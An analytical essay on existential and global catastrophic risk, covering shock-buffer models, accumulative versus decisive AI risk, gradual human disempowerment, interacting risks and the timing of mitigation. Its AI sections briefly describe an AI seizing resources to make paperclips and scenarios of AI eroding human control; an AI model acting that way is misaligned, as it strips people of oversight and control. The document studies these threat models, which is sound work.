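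Liu and colleagues also describe vulnerabilities that people keep on purpose. A country may keep nuclear missiles ready to launch on warning because it thinks this deters attack, even though its warning systems can give false alarms. After Hurricane Katrina, the American government spent billions of dollars rebuilding New Orleans, knowing the city would remain unsafe. People had good reasons to want their homes back. Such cases support the first premise because they show that people may leave a known weakness in place for the sake of something else they value.

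Liu and colleagues concede that vulnerability can't cause a catastrophe without a trigger, though they think the trigger could be a minor event or many events that nobody notices. They cite the historian Niall Ferguson, who compares civilisations to a sandcastle that one more grain can bring down. Some weak societies have fallen after fairly small shocks, but it is less clear how often this happens, because historians write more about societies that collapsed than about equally weak ones that survived.

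Weakening a system may have a small effect on risk or an enormous one, depending on the shocks it faces. The formula isn't much help in judging which, because in a product of three numbers, doubling the vulnerability always doubles the risk.

### A model of a shrinking buffer

Suppose a system fails in any year when a shock exceeds its buffer. The buffer might be stored grain, spare hospital beds or money a government can borrow in an emergency. It starts at 100 units, and one shock occurs each year, with an average size of 10.

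If shock sizes follow an exponential distribution, each extra unit of size makes a shock rarer by the same factor. The yearly chance of a shock larger than the buffer B is e^(−B/10). Losing 10 units of buffer therefore multiplies the chance of failure by e, or about 2.7, and losing 50 units multiplies it by e⁵, or about 148.

If shock sizes follow a power law with a tail exponent of 2, very large shocks are much more common. With a minimum shock of 5, the average is again 10, and the yearly chance that a shock exceeds the buffer B and causes failure is (5/B)². Halving the buffer then makes failure only four times as likely.

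| Buffer | Yearly chance of failure, exponential shocks | Yearly chance of failure, power-law shocks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0045% | 0.25% |
| 75 | 0.055% | 0.44% |
| 50 | 0.67% | 1.0% |
| 25 | 8.2% | 4.0% |

With exponential shocks, cutting the buffer from 100 to 50 raises the expected rate of failure from once in about 22,000 years to once in about 150 years. With power-law shocks, the same cut raises it from once in 400 years to once in 100 years.

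How strong the accumulation argument is therefore depends on how shock sizes are distributed. Restoring the lost buffer would remove more than 99% of the risk if the distribution is exponential, but only 75% if it follows a power law. In the power-law case, the remaining risk of 0.25% a year would still add up to a 22% chance of failure over a century, all from shocks large enough to overwhelm a healthy system. Researchers who concentrate on large hazards would then be working on a major part of the problem.

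However, the ratios of 148 and 4 exaggerate the difference between the two cases. Halving the buffer adds 0.67 percentage points of yearly risk in the first case and 0.75 in the second, power-law case. The power-law ratio is smaller because the risk was already higher before the buffer was halved. So slow damage can add as much risk in a world of frequent enormous shocks as in a calmer one, although it accounts for a smaller share of the total.

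Nobody knows which distribution better describes the shocks civilisation faces. Clare assumed deaths in war follow a power law, but a city's demand for electricity varies much less. Civilisation also has many buffers, and a single number can't represent them all.

The model also shows why slow damage can be hard to detect from whether the system has failed. If the buffer shrinks by one unit a year from 100 to 50, exponentially distributed shocks give about a 7% chance of failure over the fifty years. Only about half a percentage point of that risk falls in the first 25 years, while nearly two-thirds of the total falls in the last ten. Twenty-five years without a failure would therefore be poor evidence that the system was safe, and people would need to measure the buffer itself.

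### Accumulative AI risk

Kasirzadeh applies the accumulation argument to artificial intelligence and distinguishes two hypotheses. The decisive hypothesis is that a superintelligent AI causes an abrupt catastrophe. The usual example is an AI that takes over the world's resources to make as many paperclips as possible. The accumulative hypothesis is that many AI systems cause smaller disruptions, which gradually weaken society until some event triggers an unrecoverable collapse.

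Kasirzadeh divides this process into four stages. It begins with a perturbation, such as a software bug or corrupted data. The effects then spread through a network, as when one automated trading error prompts other trading programs to respond. In the third stage, the effects compound. AI systems may build on one another's mistakes, or a disturbance may set off a reaction that makes it worse. For example, a government might increase surveillance, meet resistance from its citizens and respond with still more surveillance, weakening democratic institutions each time. In the last stage, a catastrophic transition, the whole system crosses a threshold and changes abruptly.

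A superintelligence might pass through similar stages, but Kasirzadeh expects it to be a single source of disruption with access to almost every important system, and each gain in power would help it gain more. On the accumulative hypothesis, by contrast, each AI system affects only part of society. The danger grows as these local effects interact and society becomes less able to correct them.

Kasirzadeh's main illustration is a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Fake media have made rational public debate almost impossible, and mass surveillance is routine. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents, markets crash, and riots break out. Years of disinformation have left people too distrustful to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger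 wars.

This scenario makes a good case that earlier harms could worsen a disaster, but it illustrates the third premise poorly, because simultaneous blackouts on three continents would be an extraordinary shock even for a healthy society. In the model's terms, Kasirzadeh has both shrunk the buffer and enlarged the shock. This may be realistic, since the same technology could do both. With the buffer down to 50, increasing the average exponential shock from 10 to 12 would raise the yearly chance of failure from 0.67% to 1.55%. But part of the danger would then come from a conventional hazard, and protecting power grids would help regardless of how much people trusted one another.

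Kasirzadeh also responds to the objection that cumulative effects are too complex to track, accepting the complexity but arguing that a model that accounts for it can guide monitoring of critical thresholds and early warning signs. That is a reason to study accumulation, but Kasirzadeh leaves open where the thresholds lie and how anyone could recognise that society was close to one. Without a way to measure this, it would be hard to tell a society nearing collapse from one with serious but manageable problems.

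### Does damage arrive faster than repair?

Kasirzadeh compares accumulating AI harms to greenhouse gas emissions, which each seem minor but together change the climate. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) gives growing polarisation on social media as an example of slow, large-scale erosion. Carbon dioxide fits the first premise unusually well, but social harms may not, because people can regain trust in one another, find new jobs and repeal bad laws.

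Harms can still accumulate even if none of them is permanent. If damage removes 5 units from the buffer every year and people restore a fifth of whatever is missing, the buffer settles at 75, where yearly repair matches the damage. If people restore only a tenth of what is missing, it settles at 50. With exponentially distributed shocks, this slower repair makes failure about 12 times as likely.

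Kuhlemann's *Complexity, creeping normalcy and conceit* (2019) offers a possible explanation for why repair might be slow. Kuhlemann divides global catastrophic risks into "sexy" and "unsexy" ones. Nathaniel Cooke's *a gentle introduction to risk frameworks beyond forecasting* summarises sexy risks as neatly defined and centred on technology, and unsexy risks as building up gradually through human behaviour. In the talk *Sexy vs Unsexy catastrophic risks* (2019), Kuhlemann argues that people neglect unsexy risks, play them down or describe them as a different kind of problem. The complexity and slow "creep" of these risks trigger common biases in human judgement.

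"Creeping normalcy" is the geographer Jared Diamond's term for decline so gradual that people accept each new state as normal. Ordinary variation makes such a decline harder to notice. If harvests fell by an average of 1% a year but varied randomly with a standard deviation of 10%, each harvest would still have about a 47% chance of being larger than the previous year's. A farmer comparing this year with last year would have almost no evidence of the trend. A statistician with fifty years of records would find it easily, so creeping harms are hardest to notice where nobody keeps good records.

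Kuhlemann's main example is overpopulation, which also shows how slow harms can leave time to adapt. World population growth has fallen from about 2% a year in the late 1960s to below 1%, mainly because people have smaller families, and the United Nations projected in 2024 that the total would peak in the 2080s. The total is still rising, as is consumption per person, so concern about pressure on resources remains fair. But the slowdown shows that a harmful trend need not continue until it causes a collapse.

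In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) treat the broader objection that institutions will adapt as a substantial reason for caution about predictions of catastrophe. Aviation, medicine, nuclear energy and finance have all developed standards and regulators to deal with their dangers. But this record doesn't guarantee that safeguards will be good enough in a new case, because institutions can improve and still fall behind.

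Aviation may also be an unusually favourable example. A plane crash is obvious, and investigators can often find its cause and recommend a change. If institutions learn mainly from accidents, they will learn more slowly about harms that never cause a clear accident, such as a gradual loss of trust in government.

Disruption from AI can also limit itself by slowing AI development. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual accounts of AI risk, including Kasirzadeh's, for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption. AI depends on many of the systems it might weaken. Data centres need electricity, chips from long supply chains and a great deal of investment. An economic crisis would probably slow AI development well before it became severe enough to threaten civilisation, which might give people time to repair some of the damage. The crisis would also leave them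 with less money for repairs, so the net effect is uncertain.

### Do the harms weaken the same system?

Harms can persist without adding up. Suppose shock sizes are exponentially distributed and a system with a buffer of 100 has a 0.0045% chance of failing each year. If ten harms each remove 5 units from that buffer, it falls to 50 and the yearly chance of failure rises to 0.67%. If each harm instead affects a different system with its own buffer of 100, each system's yearly chance of failing rises only to 0.0075%. The accumulation argument is therefore incomplete without a reason to think that unemployment, disinformation and surveillance use up the same reserves.

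The most plausible shared reserve is the ability to coordinate. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that a society might keep its equipment and expertise but lose the ability to organise them in a crisis. Unemployment can reduce a government's revenue, disinformation can lead people to ignore its emergency instructions, and surveillance can make them unwilling to cooperate with it. All three would weaken the response to a pandemic, for example. But local groups may keep coordinating when a national government can't, and some kinds of cooperation increase during disasters.

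Kasirzadeh expects interacting disruptions to have a combined effect greater than their separate initial impacts. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that risks can still be additive when disruptions interact. If risk means expected loss, the expected total loss is the sum of the individual expected losses, whether or not those losses are related. Suppose two disruptions each have a 10% chance of happening in a given year, and each causes a loss of 10 units when it happens. The expected total loss is 2 units a year whether the disruptions are independent or always happen together.

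This rule applies to average losses, but the accumulation argument is about the chance of crossing a threshold. Correlation affects that chance, as it does when only a double disaster would be existential. A system with a buffer of 15 units would survive either disruption alone but fail if both happened in the same year. The chance of that is 1% if the disruptions are independent and 10% if they always happen together.

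Interactions can also raise the expected loss if one disruption makes another more damaging. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore recommend estimating each loss within the interacting system, because figures from separate studies may omit these effects. They also note that some interactions reduce harm, such as when one institution contains damage that another has failed to stop.

### Would the collapse be permanent?

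The model's 0.67% is the yearly chance of any collapse, including one from which people recover. The yearly existential risk would be 0.0067% if one collapse in a hundred were permanent, and 0.067% if one in ten were. An argument that explains only why society might collapse therefore leaves out the share of collapses that would be permanent, which could greatly change the estimate of existential risk.

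Sienicki and Sienicki argue that anyone who claims a collapse would be irreversible must separately explain what would remove every realistic route to recovery. A long period without recovery is not enough, because a society that remained poor for two centuries might still recover in the third. They don't take past recoveries as a guarantee either, because a future disaster could destroy things that earlier ones left intact.

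Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without causing human extinction or an unrecoverable loss. Kasirzadeh replies that earlier civilisations were more isolated, while today's world is so interconnected that trouble in one region can quickly spread everywhere, as COVID-19 did. Liu and colleagues similarly argue that the world's once separate civilisations have merged into one.

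These replies give good reason to expect a modern collapse to spread further and to leave fewer unaffected societies able to help, but they provide much less evidence about how long it would last. COVID-19 reached almost every country, but world output passed its 2019 level again in 2021. Connections between countries also helped the recovery by spreading vaccines and the knowledge of how to make them. Kasirzadeh describes a terrible breakdown in the 2040 scenario but doesn't explain why the survivors could never rebuild.

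*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) includes accumulative harms in its survey of AI risks, but cites Rodriguez's work for the view that unrecoverable collapse is extremely unlikely. Rodriguez's optimism rested partly on the food stores, farming skills and scattered populations of today's world. An accumulation theorist could reply that slow harms might weaken these advantages before a collapse. For example, soil might erode, traditional farming skills might disappear as people moved to cities, and countries might stop keeping food reserves.

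This reply connects slow damage to permanence, because the same process would make collapse more likely and recovery harder. But it doesn't establish that the damage would go far enough to prevent recovery. A much smaller population would need less farmland and could salvage metal and tools from abandoned cities. People can also relearn how to farm, although many might starve in the meantime. To make the collapse permanent, slow harms would have to destroy what even a small number of survivors needed, almost everywhere and for a very long time.

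### Gradual disempowerment

Some gradual losses might become permanent without a collapse. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue that incremental AI development could erode human influence over the economy, culture and government until people could no longer recover it. Governments and businesses serve people partly because they depend on them as taxpayers, workers, soldiers and customers. If AI took over most of these roles, institutions would have less practical reason to respond to what people want. Kulveit and colleagues think this could follow from ordinary incentives, without a hostile AI or a single transformative advance.

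*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes an economic version of this process. As AI becomes more capable, firms use it more widely and people lose their jobs, until many can't afford basic necessities. The last step isn't inevitable, because a highly productive economy could support everyone if governments taxed it and shared the proceeds. That would depend on people without economic power still having enough political power to insist on it.

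Because this process needs no collapse, it doesn't fit the buffer model. Sienicki and Sienicki count such outcomes separately:

existential risk = P(catastrophe) × P(permanent loss | catastrophe) + P(permanent loss without catastrophe)

Here "catastrophe" means a civilisation-wide disaster, whether or not it leads to a permanent loss. The third premise of the accumulation argument matters only for the first part of this sum. Gradual disempowerment belongs to the second part and depends mainly on whether people could take back the authority they had given up.

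People can often reverse such decisions. A company can replace software with staff, and voters can remove a government. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that people need the practical ability to do this as well as the legal right. If nobody remembered how to run a power grid without AI, switching the AI off might be legal but intolerably disruptive. The lost knowledge alone would make the change difficult to reverse, but people could train new engineers over several years.

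A permanent loss would probably require something that kept people from regaining control, such as automated police and armies. Dictators have always needed human soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd, and several regimes have fallen when they did refuse. A government with a fully automated force would not have this weakness. It might still lose power through a foreign war, a technical failure or a quarrel among its leaders, so automated forces would not guarantee that the loss was permanent. But they explain why recovery might fail more specifically than the 2040 scenario does.

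## Why do interacting risks make mitigation harder?

Ord's criticism of studying dangers one at a time applies well beyond existential risk. In *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World*, Wiener (2020) finds the same approach in toxicology, where experimenters give animals a single substance, and in regulation, where each agency has its own mission. Treating risks separately does little harm when they don't interact, but when they do, a sensible plan for one risk may fail because of another or make the other worse.

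### Competition for capacity

During the COVID-19 pandemic, hospitals delayed treatment for other conditions, such as heart disease, to make room for patients with the virus. These delays could kill people who never caught the virus. Efforts to reduce global risks compete in the same way for money, expertise and political attention. A foreign minister who spends months on a war has less time to negotiate safety rules for laboratories.

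The usual test of a policy is whether its benefits exceed its costs. Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that applying this test to each catastrophe separately can give the wrong answer. Even if averting each one alone would be worth the cost, society should not necessarily avert them all.

Mitigation is harder partly because paying to avert one risk leaves less money for everything else. Suppose a country has an income of 100 and faces ten dangers, each of which would cost 8 to avert. The first payment reduces its income from 100 to 92, and the tenth from 28 to 20. If every halving of income does equal harm, the tenth payment does about four times as much harm as the first, so a benefit that justified the first might not justify the tenth. The world spends a far smaller share of its income on existential risk, and for now expertise and political attention are probably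 scarcer than money.

### Loss of cooperation

The COVID-19 pandemic interrupted a safeguard against nuclear danger, and the war in Ukraine then made that safeguard much harder to restore. In March 2020 the United States and Russia stopped inspecting each other's nuclear bases under the New START arms treaty. The inspections had not resumed when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. A year later Russia suspended its participation in the treaty, although it said it would keep to the limits on warheads.

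A government can borrow money to replace lost equipment, but money can't restore a rival's trust. One failure can also lead to others. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how damaged infrastructure can impair communication, which makes coordination harder, while economic losses leave less money for repairs. Planners should therefore check whether their response to one crisis would still work during another. For example, a pandemic plan that relies on countries sharing virus samples might fail just after a war.

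Crises don't always destroy cooperation. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 frightened both superpowers, and the next year they set up a hotline and agreed to a partial ban on nuclear tests. They also worked together to eradicate smallpox during the Cold War. But it would be unwise to rely on a crisis to make countries cooperate, especially if the crisis is a war between them.

### Risk-risk trade-offs

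A policy that reduces one risk may increase another. Controls on air pollution, for instance, can produce hazardous solid waste. In *Risk versus risk* (1995), Graham and Wiener called on policymakers to analyse these risk-risk trade-offs. The danger that a policy is meant to reduce is the target risk, and a danger that it increases is a countervailing risk.

*Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* (Wiener, 1998) gives figures for airbags in American cars. ("Iatrogenic" means caused by medical treatment.) By 1997, driver's-side airbags had saved about 1,500 lives and killed 19 drivers, while passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children. Airbags saved far more people than they killed overall, but those on the passenger side killed one child for about every five people they saved.

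Wiener represents the choice with a curve called the risk protection frontier, which shows the best available combinations of protection against two risks. Making airbags less powerful is a move along the curve, since fewer children die but the airbags save fewer adults. An airbag that adjusts to the size of the passenger shifts the curve outward, because it can protect both groups better. Graham and Wiener call this a "risk-superior move". Putting children in the back seat was another, and it didn't require a new kind of airbag.

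Policymakers often overlook side effects, which Wiener blames on narrow mandates, common errors of judgement, and the cost of studying every possible consequence. The people who bear the countervailing risk may also have no say in the decision.

Countervailing risks are easy to exaggerate, though. Workers who clean up a toxic site may get hurt, but they would have faced some danger in other jobs too, so only the added danger counts against the clean-up. Wiener thinks risk regulation over the three decades before 1998 almost certainly did more good than harm. A side effect is therefore a reason to measure it and look for a better design, but only sometimes a reason to abandon the policy.

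With most risks, regulators can try a policy, see what happens and revise it. An existential catastrophe would leave no such opportunity, which Wiener considers the strongest case for taking precautions. But a precaution could create another catastrophic risk. For example, the philosopher Nick Bostrom has discussed extreme surveillance and policing as a way to stop people from using very destructive technologies. In *Democratising Risk*, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp warn that an authoritarian state could take over such a system.

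### Unclear causes and divided responsibility

Anyone deciding how much to spend on a remedy needs to know how much harm its target causes. This is hard to determine when causes interact, because their joint effect may differ from the sum of their separate effects. Wiener mentions people who both smoke and come into contact with asbestos. Suppose, with invented figures, that lung cancer kills this many people each year:

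| | No asbestos | Asbestos |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers | 10 per 100,000 | 50 per 100,000 |
| Smokers | 100 per 100,000 | 500 per 100,000 |

Removing asbestos would prevent 40 deaths per 100,000 among non-smokers but 400 among smokers. An official who studied a town with few smokers could therefore greatly underestimate the value of removing asbestos where smoking is more common. The deaths prevented by each remedy would also overlap, as the shares attributed to each risk factor do. Among smokers who work with asbestos, a workplace safety agency could claim 400 prevented deaths and a tobacco agency 450, but removing both risks would prevent only 490.

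The problem is worse when the effects appear in someone else's field. In 2020, researchers were investigating whether air pollution made COVID-19 more severe. If it did, cleaner air would save lives in an epidemic, but the evidence would be in hospital records that the people who set air-quality budgets might never see.

Even when people know that risks are connected, often nobody has the authority to act on the connection. The Congressional Research Service's *Environmental, Health, and Safety Tradeoffs* gives the example of the United States Congress, where each appropriations subcommittee usually compares only the programmes within its own jurisdiction. One subcommittee funds disease surveillance and another funds nuclear security, so neither can decide that a million dollars would do more good in the other's field.

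Graham and Wiener proposed a "council of risk analysts" to look ahead for such problems and settle trade-offs between agencies. The World Bank later cited the idea when it recommended national risk boards. Such a board could help within one country but would have no power over another country's laboratories or missiles. It would also need to limit its work, since almost every policy has some effect on almost every risk. Wiener suggests studying a further side effect only when the likely improvement in the decision is worth the cost and delay.

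### Solutions that complement one another

Interactions also affect how much each solution reduces the total risk. If the world faced a single existential risk, with a 20% chance of happening this century, removing it would raise the chance of survival by 20 percentage points. With five independent risks of 20% each, multiplying the chances of escaping each one gives a 33% chance of surviving them all. Removing one risk raises this to 41%, a gain of about 8 points. The solution works just as well, but in 59% of the futures where it prevents a catastrophe, at least one of the other four happens anyway.

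| Risks left | Total risk | Gain from removing one more |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67.2% | 8.2 points |
| 4 | 59.0% | 10.2 points |
| 3 | 48.8% | 12.8 points |
| 2 | 36.0% | 16.0 points |
| 1 | 20.0% | 20.0 points |

Removing each risk multiplies the chance of survival by 1.25, which adds more percentage points when survival is already likely. Work on one risk is therefore worth more once the others are under control. This doesn't justify delay, because the order of removal doesn't affect the total gain, and the 20-point gain at the bottom of the table is only possible after the smaller gains above it.

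The table also shows that judging projects separately can undervalue them. If five funders each assumed that the other four risks would remain, they would value their projects at 8.2 points each, or 41 points in total, but the five projects together are worth 67. Martin and Pindyck's result shows that a set of projects may instead be worth less than separate assessments suggest. Assessors therefore need to consider the projects' combined benefits and combined costs.

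This matters more when the total risk is larger. On Ord's estimates, with the risks treated as independent, removing the one-in-30 risk from engineered pandemics would reduce the total risk by about 2.8 percentage points instead of 3.3. That difference is fairly small, and uncertainty about the one-in-30 estimate matters far more. If the total risk were two-thirds, the difference would be large enough to change which projects looked worthwhile.

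Some solutions are substitutes instead. If a collapse would require both a war and a pandemic, preventing one is enough, and also preventing the other adds no protection against that collapse. The same is true of two safeguards that would each stop the same accident. It is worth checking whether each of two risks could destroy humanity's potential alone before assuming that more work on one makes work on the other more valuable.

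### The case for working on shared factors

One answer to these difficulties is to work on something that affects many risks at once. Suppose better coordination between governments lowered each of the five 20% risks by a tenth, to 18%. Total risk would fall by 4.3 percentage points, slightly more than it would from halving only one of the five. A modest improvement can therefore reduce total risk as much as a large reduction in a single risk, provided it affects all of them.

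*Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks* (Yang and Sandberg, 2023) compares the world to a tightrope walker, who could be protected by preventing every gust of wind or by carrying a balancing pole that helps against all of them. The paper compares the pole to collective intelligence, a group's ability to combine what its members know and solve problems together. Governments and scientists would need this ability in a pandemic, a nuclear crisis or a failure of agriculture.

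Experiments provide some evidence that groups have such a general ability. When researchers gave small groups a wide range of tasks, including brainstorming, negotiation and moral reasoning, some groups did better than others at most of them. A single factor accounted for 43% of the variation in performance. How members interacted mattered more than their individual skill, and groups did better when members spoke for roughly equal amounts of time. In another experiment, a prediction market was more accurate than extrapolation from past trends at forecasting rates of epidemic disease.

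This evidence supports better forecasting and better-run expert committees, but it is much weaker on relations between great powers. Members of a laboratory group share a goal, whereas rival governments may understand a situation well and still want different things. Yang and Sandberg regard shared goals as important for diverse groups, and rivals often lack them. Better collective decisions could even make a military alliance more dangerous to its enemies.

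For example, a nuclear war, a very large volcanic eruption or an asteroid impact could fill the sky with smoke or dust and ruin harvests. Foods that need little sunlight, such as protein grown from bacteria, could help after any of the three, so people can prepare for such a famine without knowing which disaster will cause it.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) similarly recommends against focusing only on direct routes to existential catastrophe from AI. AI-enabled cyberattacks could make war more likely, for example, and manipulation by AI could undermine democracy and make permanent tyranny more likely. These possible links are a good reason to consider indirect effects, but they don't show that reducing ordinary cyberattacks is the best way to prevent existential catastrophe.

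### The case for working on single risks

Targeted work is usually easier to specify and test. In September 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits a larger one, and cut the time it takes to complete an orbit by about half an hour. Astronomers measured the change within weeks. A foundation that spends the same amount on building trust between China and America may never find out whether it changed anything, because relations also depend on elections, trade, accidents and the decisions of a few leaders.

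Broad factors also tend to be large and crowded, so one more organisation may make little difference. Governments already spend more than two trillion dollars a year on their armed forces and employ thousands of diplomats to manage relations with rivals. But parts of a crowded factor can still be neglected. Within great-power relations, for example, work on nuclear arms reduction lost a major funder when the MacArthur Foundation withdrew.

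The most serious objection is that it is often unclear whether a broad change would lower total risk or raise it. If one power disarms unilaterally, its rivals may feel safer, which could make war less likely, but if war came anyway, a worse power might win. To use invented figures, suppose disarmament lowers the chance of war from 20% to 15% but raises the chance that the worse power wins such a war from 30% to 50%. The chance of a war that the worse power wins then rises from 6% to 7.5%.

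Whether total risk rises depends on the consequences of such a victory. If any war adds 5 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, the lower chance of war reduces the risk by 0.25 points. The extra 1.5% chance of a bad victory would cancel this reduction if one in six such victories led to a permanent dictatorship that would not otherwise have happened. That proportion seems high, so disarmament looks beneficial on these figures. But weakness might also tempt a rival to attack, so disarmament might not even reduce the chance of war. People on each side will also disagree about which power is worse.

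Scientific progress is another broad factor that could raise or lower overall risk. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) models a programme that speeds up science by the equivalent of a year. This could start a period of dangerous technology sooner, so that humanity spends an extra year in it, but better science might also make every year of that period safer. The paper estimates that a year of science typically reduces conventional mortality by about 0.26%. If the yearly extinction risk fell by the same proportion, the dangerous period would have to last almost 400 years for the added safety to offset the extra year, according to a rough calculation that ignores compounding. A more targeted programme that focused on protective research might do much better.

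### Cremer and Kemp's criticism

Cremer and Kemp think the field's methods make it too quick to favour single risks, and they warn against looking for "the one hazard to kill them all". They object to separating direct risks from risk factors, because researchers understand too little about society to say which disasters could change humanity's long-term course. In their view, a danger often counts as "direct" because someone can tell a story about how it would kill everyone. This favours speculative dangers, because there is less evidence to contradict the story.

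Instead of asking whether an event or process is an existential risk, Cremer and Kemp would ask how much it raises the overall chance of extinction, given the present state of the world. The answer depends on hazard, vulnerability, exposure and how people respond. For example, Ord concentrates on supervolcanoes, but Cremer and Kemp point out that a smaller eruption could be catastrophic if it cut off infrastructure on which much of the world depended.

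Cremer and Kemp also criticise the use of expected value, which multiplies the value of an outcome by its probability. Bostrom has argued that because the future could contain an enormous number of people, even a minuscule reduction in existential risk would be worth more than saving a billion lives. Cremer and Kemp reply that such calculations are least reliable when probabilities are tiny and nobody has good evidence for them. They suggest a plausibility threshold, below which a danger would not get significant resources. However, a threshold could exclude many small risks whose total is above it. Ten independent risks of 0.5% each combine to about 4.9%, but a 1% threshold would exclude all of them.

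Their term "response risk" refers to the danger that a response will do more harm than good. They note that the United States passed the Patriot Act only 45 days after the September 2001 attacks, allowing the government to detain migrants indefinitely without prosecuting them. Governments might use fear of human extinction to justify far more drastic powers. They recommend stating moral and factual assumptions openly, involving a wider range of researchers, and letting the public take part in decisions about which risks to accept.

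The criticism of hazard lists is persuasive, and Ord's measure of a factor's contribution already addresses part of it, because it is based on how far total risk would fall. But Cremer and Kemp's argument supports broad analysis more than broad action. They observe that economists struggle to forecast national income even a year ahead. If society is that hard to predict, it is also hard to know how reforming its institutions would affect extinction risk decades later. Cremer and Kemp don't want researchers to stop studying individual hazards, and a good analysis of vulnerability may well recommend something as specific as a second port or a spare transformer.

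### When each approach does better

Work on shared factors has the greatest advantage over targeted work when several risks are of similar size. If one risk dominates, targeting it can more easily reduce total risk by the same amount. On Ord's estimates, cutting every risk by a tenth would lower the total by about 1.7 percentage points, as would cutting AI risk alone by a little under a fifth. A funder who knew a practical way to cut AI risk by that much would need evidence that the broader programme could reduce all the other risks before preferring it.

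Not knowing which risk is largest is a weaker reason to work on shared factors than it might seem. Suppose one risk is 10% and another is 1%, but nobody knows which is which. Halving one at random lowers their sum by 2.75 percentage points on average. Cutting both by a quarter lowers it by the same amount, whichever risk is larger. If research identified the larger risk, halving that one would lower the sum by 5 points.

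Work on a factor shared by several risks does better when the factor strongly affects those risks, when people know whether it raises or lowers each one, and when someone could make a specific change to it. Targeted work does better when an effective remedy exists and has small side effects. It is also safer when changing the shared factor could plausibly make the largest risk worse, since a small increase in that risk might outweigh reductions in all the others.

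Some projects have most of the advantages of both targeted and broad work. Engineers can test whether a factory can produce food without sunlight, how much it would cost and how quickly it could expand. The same factory would be useful after a nuclear war or a volcanic eruption. A crisis hotline is also specific and cheap, and it could help prevent wars with many different causes. Neither project would do much about a laboratory accident, so targeted work is still needed. But a funder who finds "better international relations" too vague could start with projects like these.

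## How does the speed of a risk change the value of acting early?

A funder who has chosen a project, such as a factory that makes food without sunlight, still has to decide how urgently to start it. The harm from delay depends on how dangerous the world will be when the project would otherwise have started working. A growing risk is smaller now than it will be later, so the first years of delay may do less harm than they would with a constant or falling risk, even if the risk is growing fast.

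### Rising, constant and falling hazards

Imagine three dangers whose hazard rates each add up to 5% over the next fifty years. The first has a constant hazard of 0.1% a year. The second grows by 5% a year, compounded continuously, from about 0.02% a year to about 0.27%. The third is the mirror image of the second and falls from 0.27% to 0.02%. (The cumulative risk is about 4.9% in each case.)

EA Forum's *Timing of existential risk mitigation* gives asteroids as an example of a roughly constant hazard and climate change as one whose worst effects would probably come later. The hazard from a new technology might fall over time if most accidents happened before people learned to handle it.

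Suppose a safety measure would permanently halve any of these hazards once it took effect. If people start it ten years late, they lose its protection for ten years:

loss from delay = ½ × total hazard between year L and year L + 10

Here L is the lead time. The table gives the loss in percentage points.

| Lead time | Constant hazard | Rising hazard | Falling hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.15 | 1.07 |
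| 20 years | 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| 40 years | 0.5 | 1.07 | 0.15 |

If the measure works at once, delay adds about seven times as much risk when the hazard is falling as when it is rising. With a lead time of 20 years, delay leaves the world unprotected between years 20 and 30, the middle of the period, where the rising and falling hazards add up to the same amount. Delay adds more risk when the hazard is rising only if the lead time is longer than 20 years.

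The hazard after year L + 10 doesn't affect the loss, because the measure would be working by then in either case. If the rising danger kept growing after year 50, that would be a stronger reason to adopt the measure at some point, but no reason to start it this year instead of in ten years' time. (All this assumes that the measure would cost the same and work equally well whenever people started it.)

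A danger may also need different remedies depending on when it strikes. The EA Forum entry notes that if climate change did enormous damage within the next decade, the cause would probably be an unforeseen feedback rather than gradual warming from industrial emissions. Cutting emissions would work too slowly to help much, but food reserves might help.

### Thresholds and deadlines

Some harms build up towards a threshold beyond which the damage is irreversible. Delay then costs nothing until a certain date, after which a remedy comes too late. Suppose the threshold is 100 times the present level of harm, and the harm grows at a rate g, compounded continuously. It reaches the threshold after this many years:

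T = ln(100) / g

If a remedy that stops the growth has a lead time of L years, people have T − L years to start it. The table assumes a lead time of 20 years.

| Growth per year | Years until the threshold | Years left to start | Harm at the latest possible start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 154 | 134 | 55% of the threshold |
| 10% | 46 | 26 | 14% of the threshold |
| 50% | 9 | 11 years too late | 0.005% of the threshold |

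With 3% growth, people could wait until the harm was more than halfway to the threshold. With 50% growth, they should have started eleven years ago, when the harm was less than a two-hundredth of its present size and few people would have noticed it. Only remedies that have a lead time of less than nine years, or that somebody has already prepared, can stop such a fast risk.

Epidemics can grow much faster still. In the early weeks of COVID-19, cases in some countries doubled about every three days, which means a hundredfold increase in 20 days. The first widely used vaccines took about eleven months to develop, which was possible only because scientists had already spent years studying related viruses and ways of making vaccines.

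Mistakes about the threshold matter most when growth is slow. If the true threshold were 50 times the present level instead of 100, the deadline would come 23 years sooner with 3% growth, but only about a year and a half sooner with 50% growth. For a fast risk, finding out how long the remedy takes is more useful than finding the exact threshold.

Usually nobody knows exactly where a threshold lies. Suppose it could be anywhere between 10 and 1,000 times the present level, with each doubling in that range equally likely to contain it. At 10% growth, the harm would cross it between years 23 and 69. A remedy started today would take effect in year 20, which is certain to be in time. Waiting ten years would create a 15% chance that the remedy came too late, and each further year would add about two percentage points. So when a threshold is uncertain, the expected loss from delay rises gradually,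 much as it does with a hazard rate.

### How interactions shorten the deadline

Another risk can bring the deadline closer by making the harm grow faster or by making the remedy take longer. In the case with 10% growth, people have 26 years to start. If a second risk raised the growth rate to 12%, they would have 18 years. If it instead lengthened the lead time from 20 years to 30, they would have 16. If it did both, they would have about eight.

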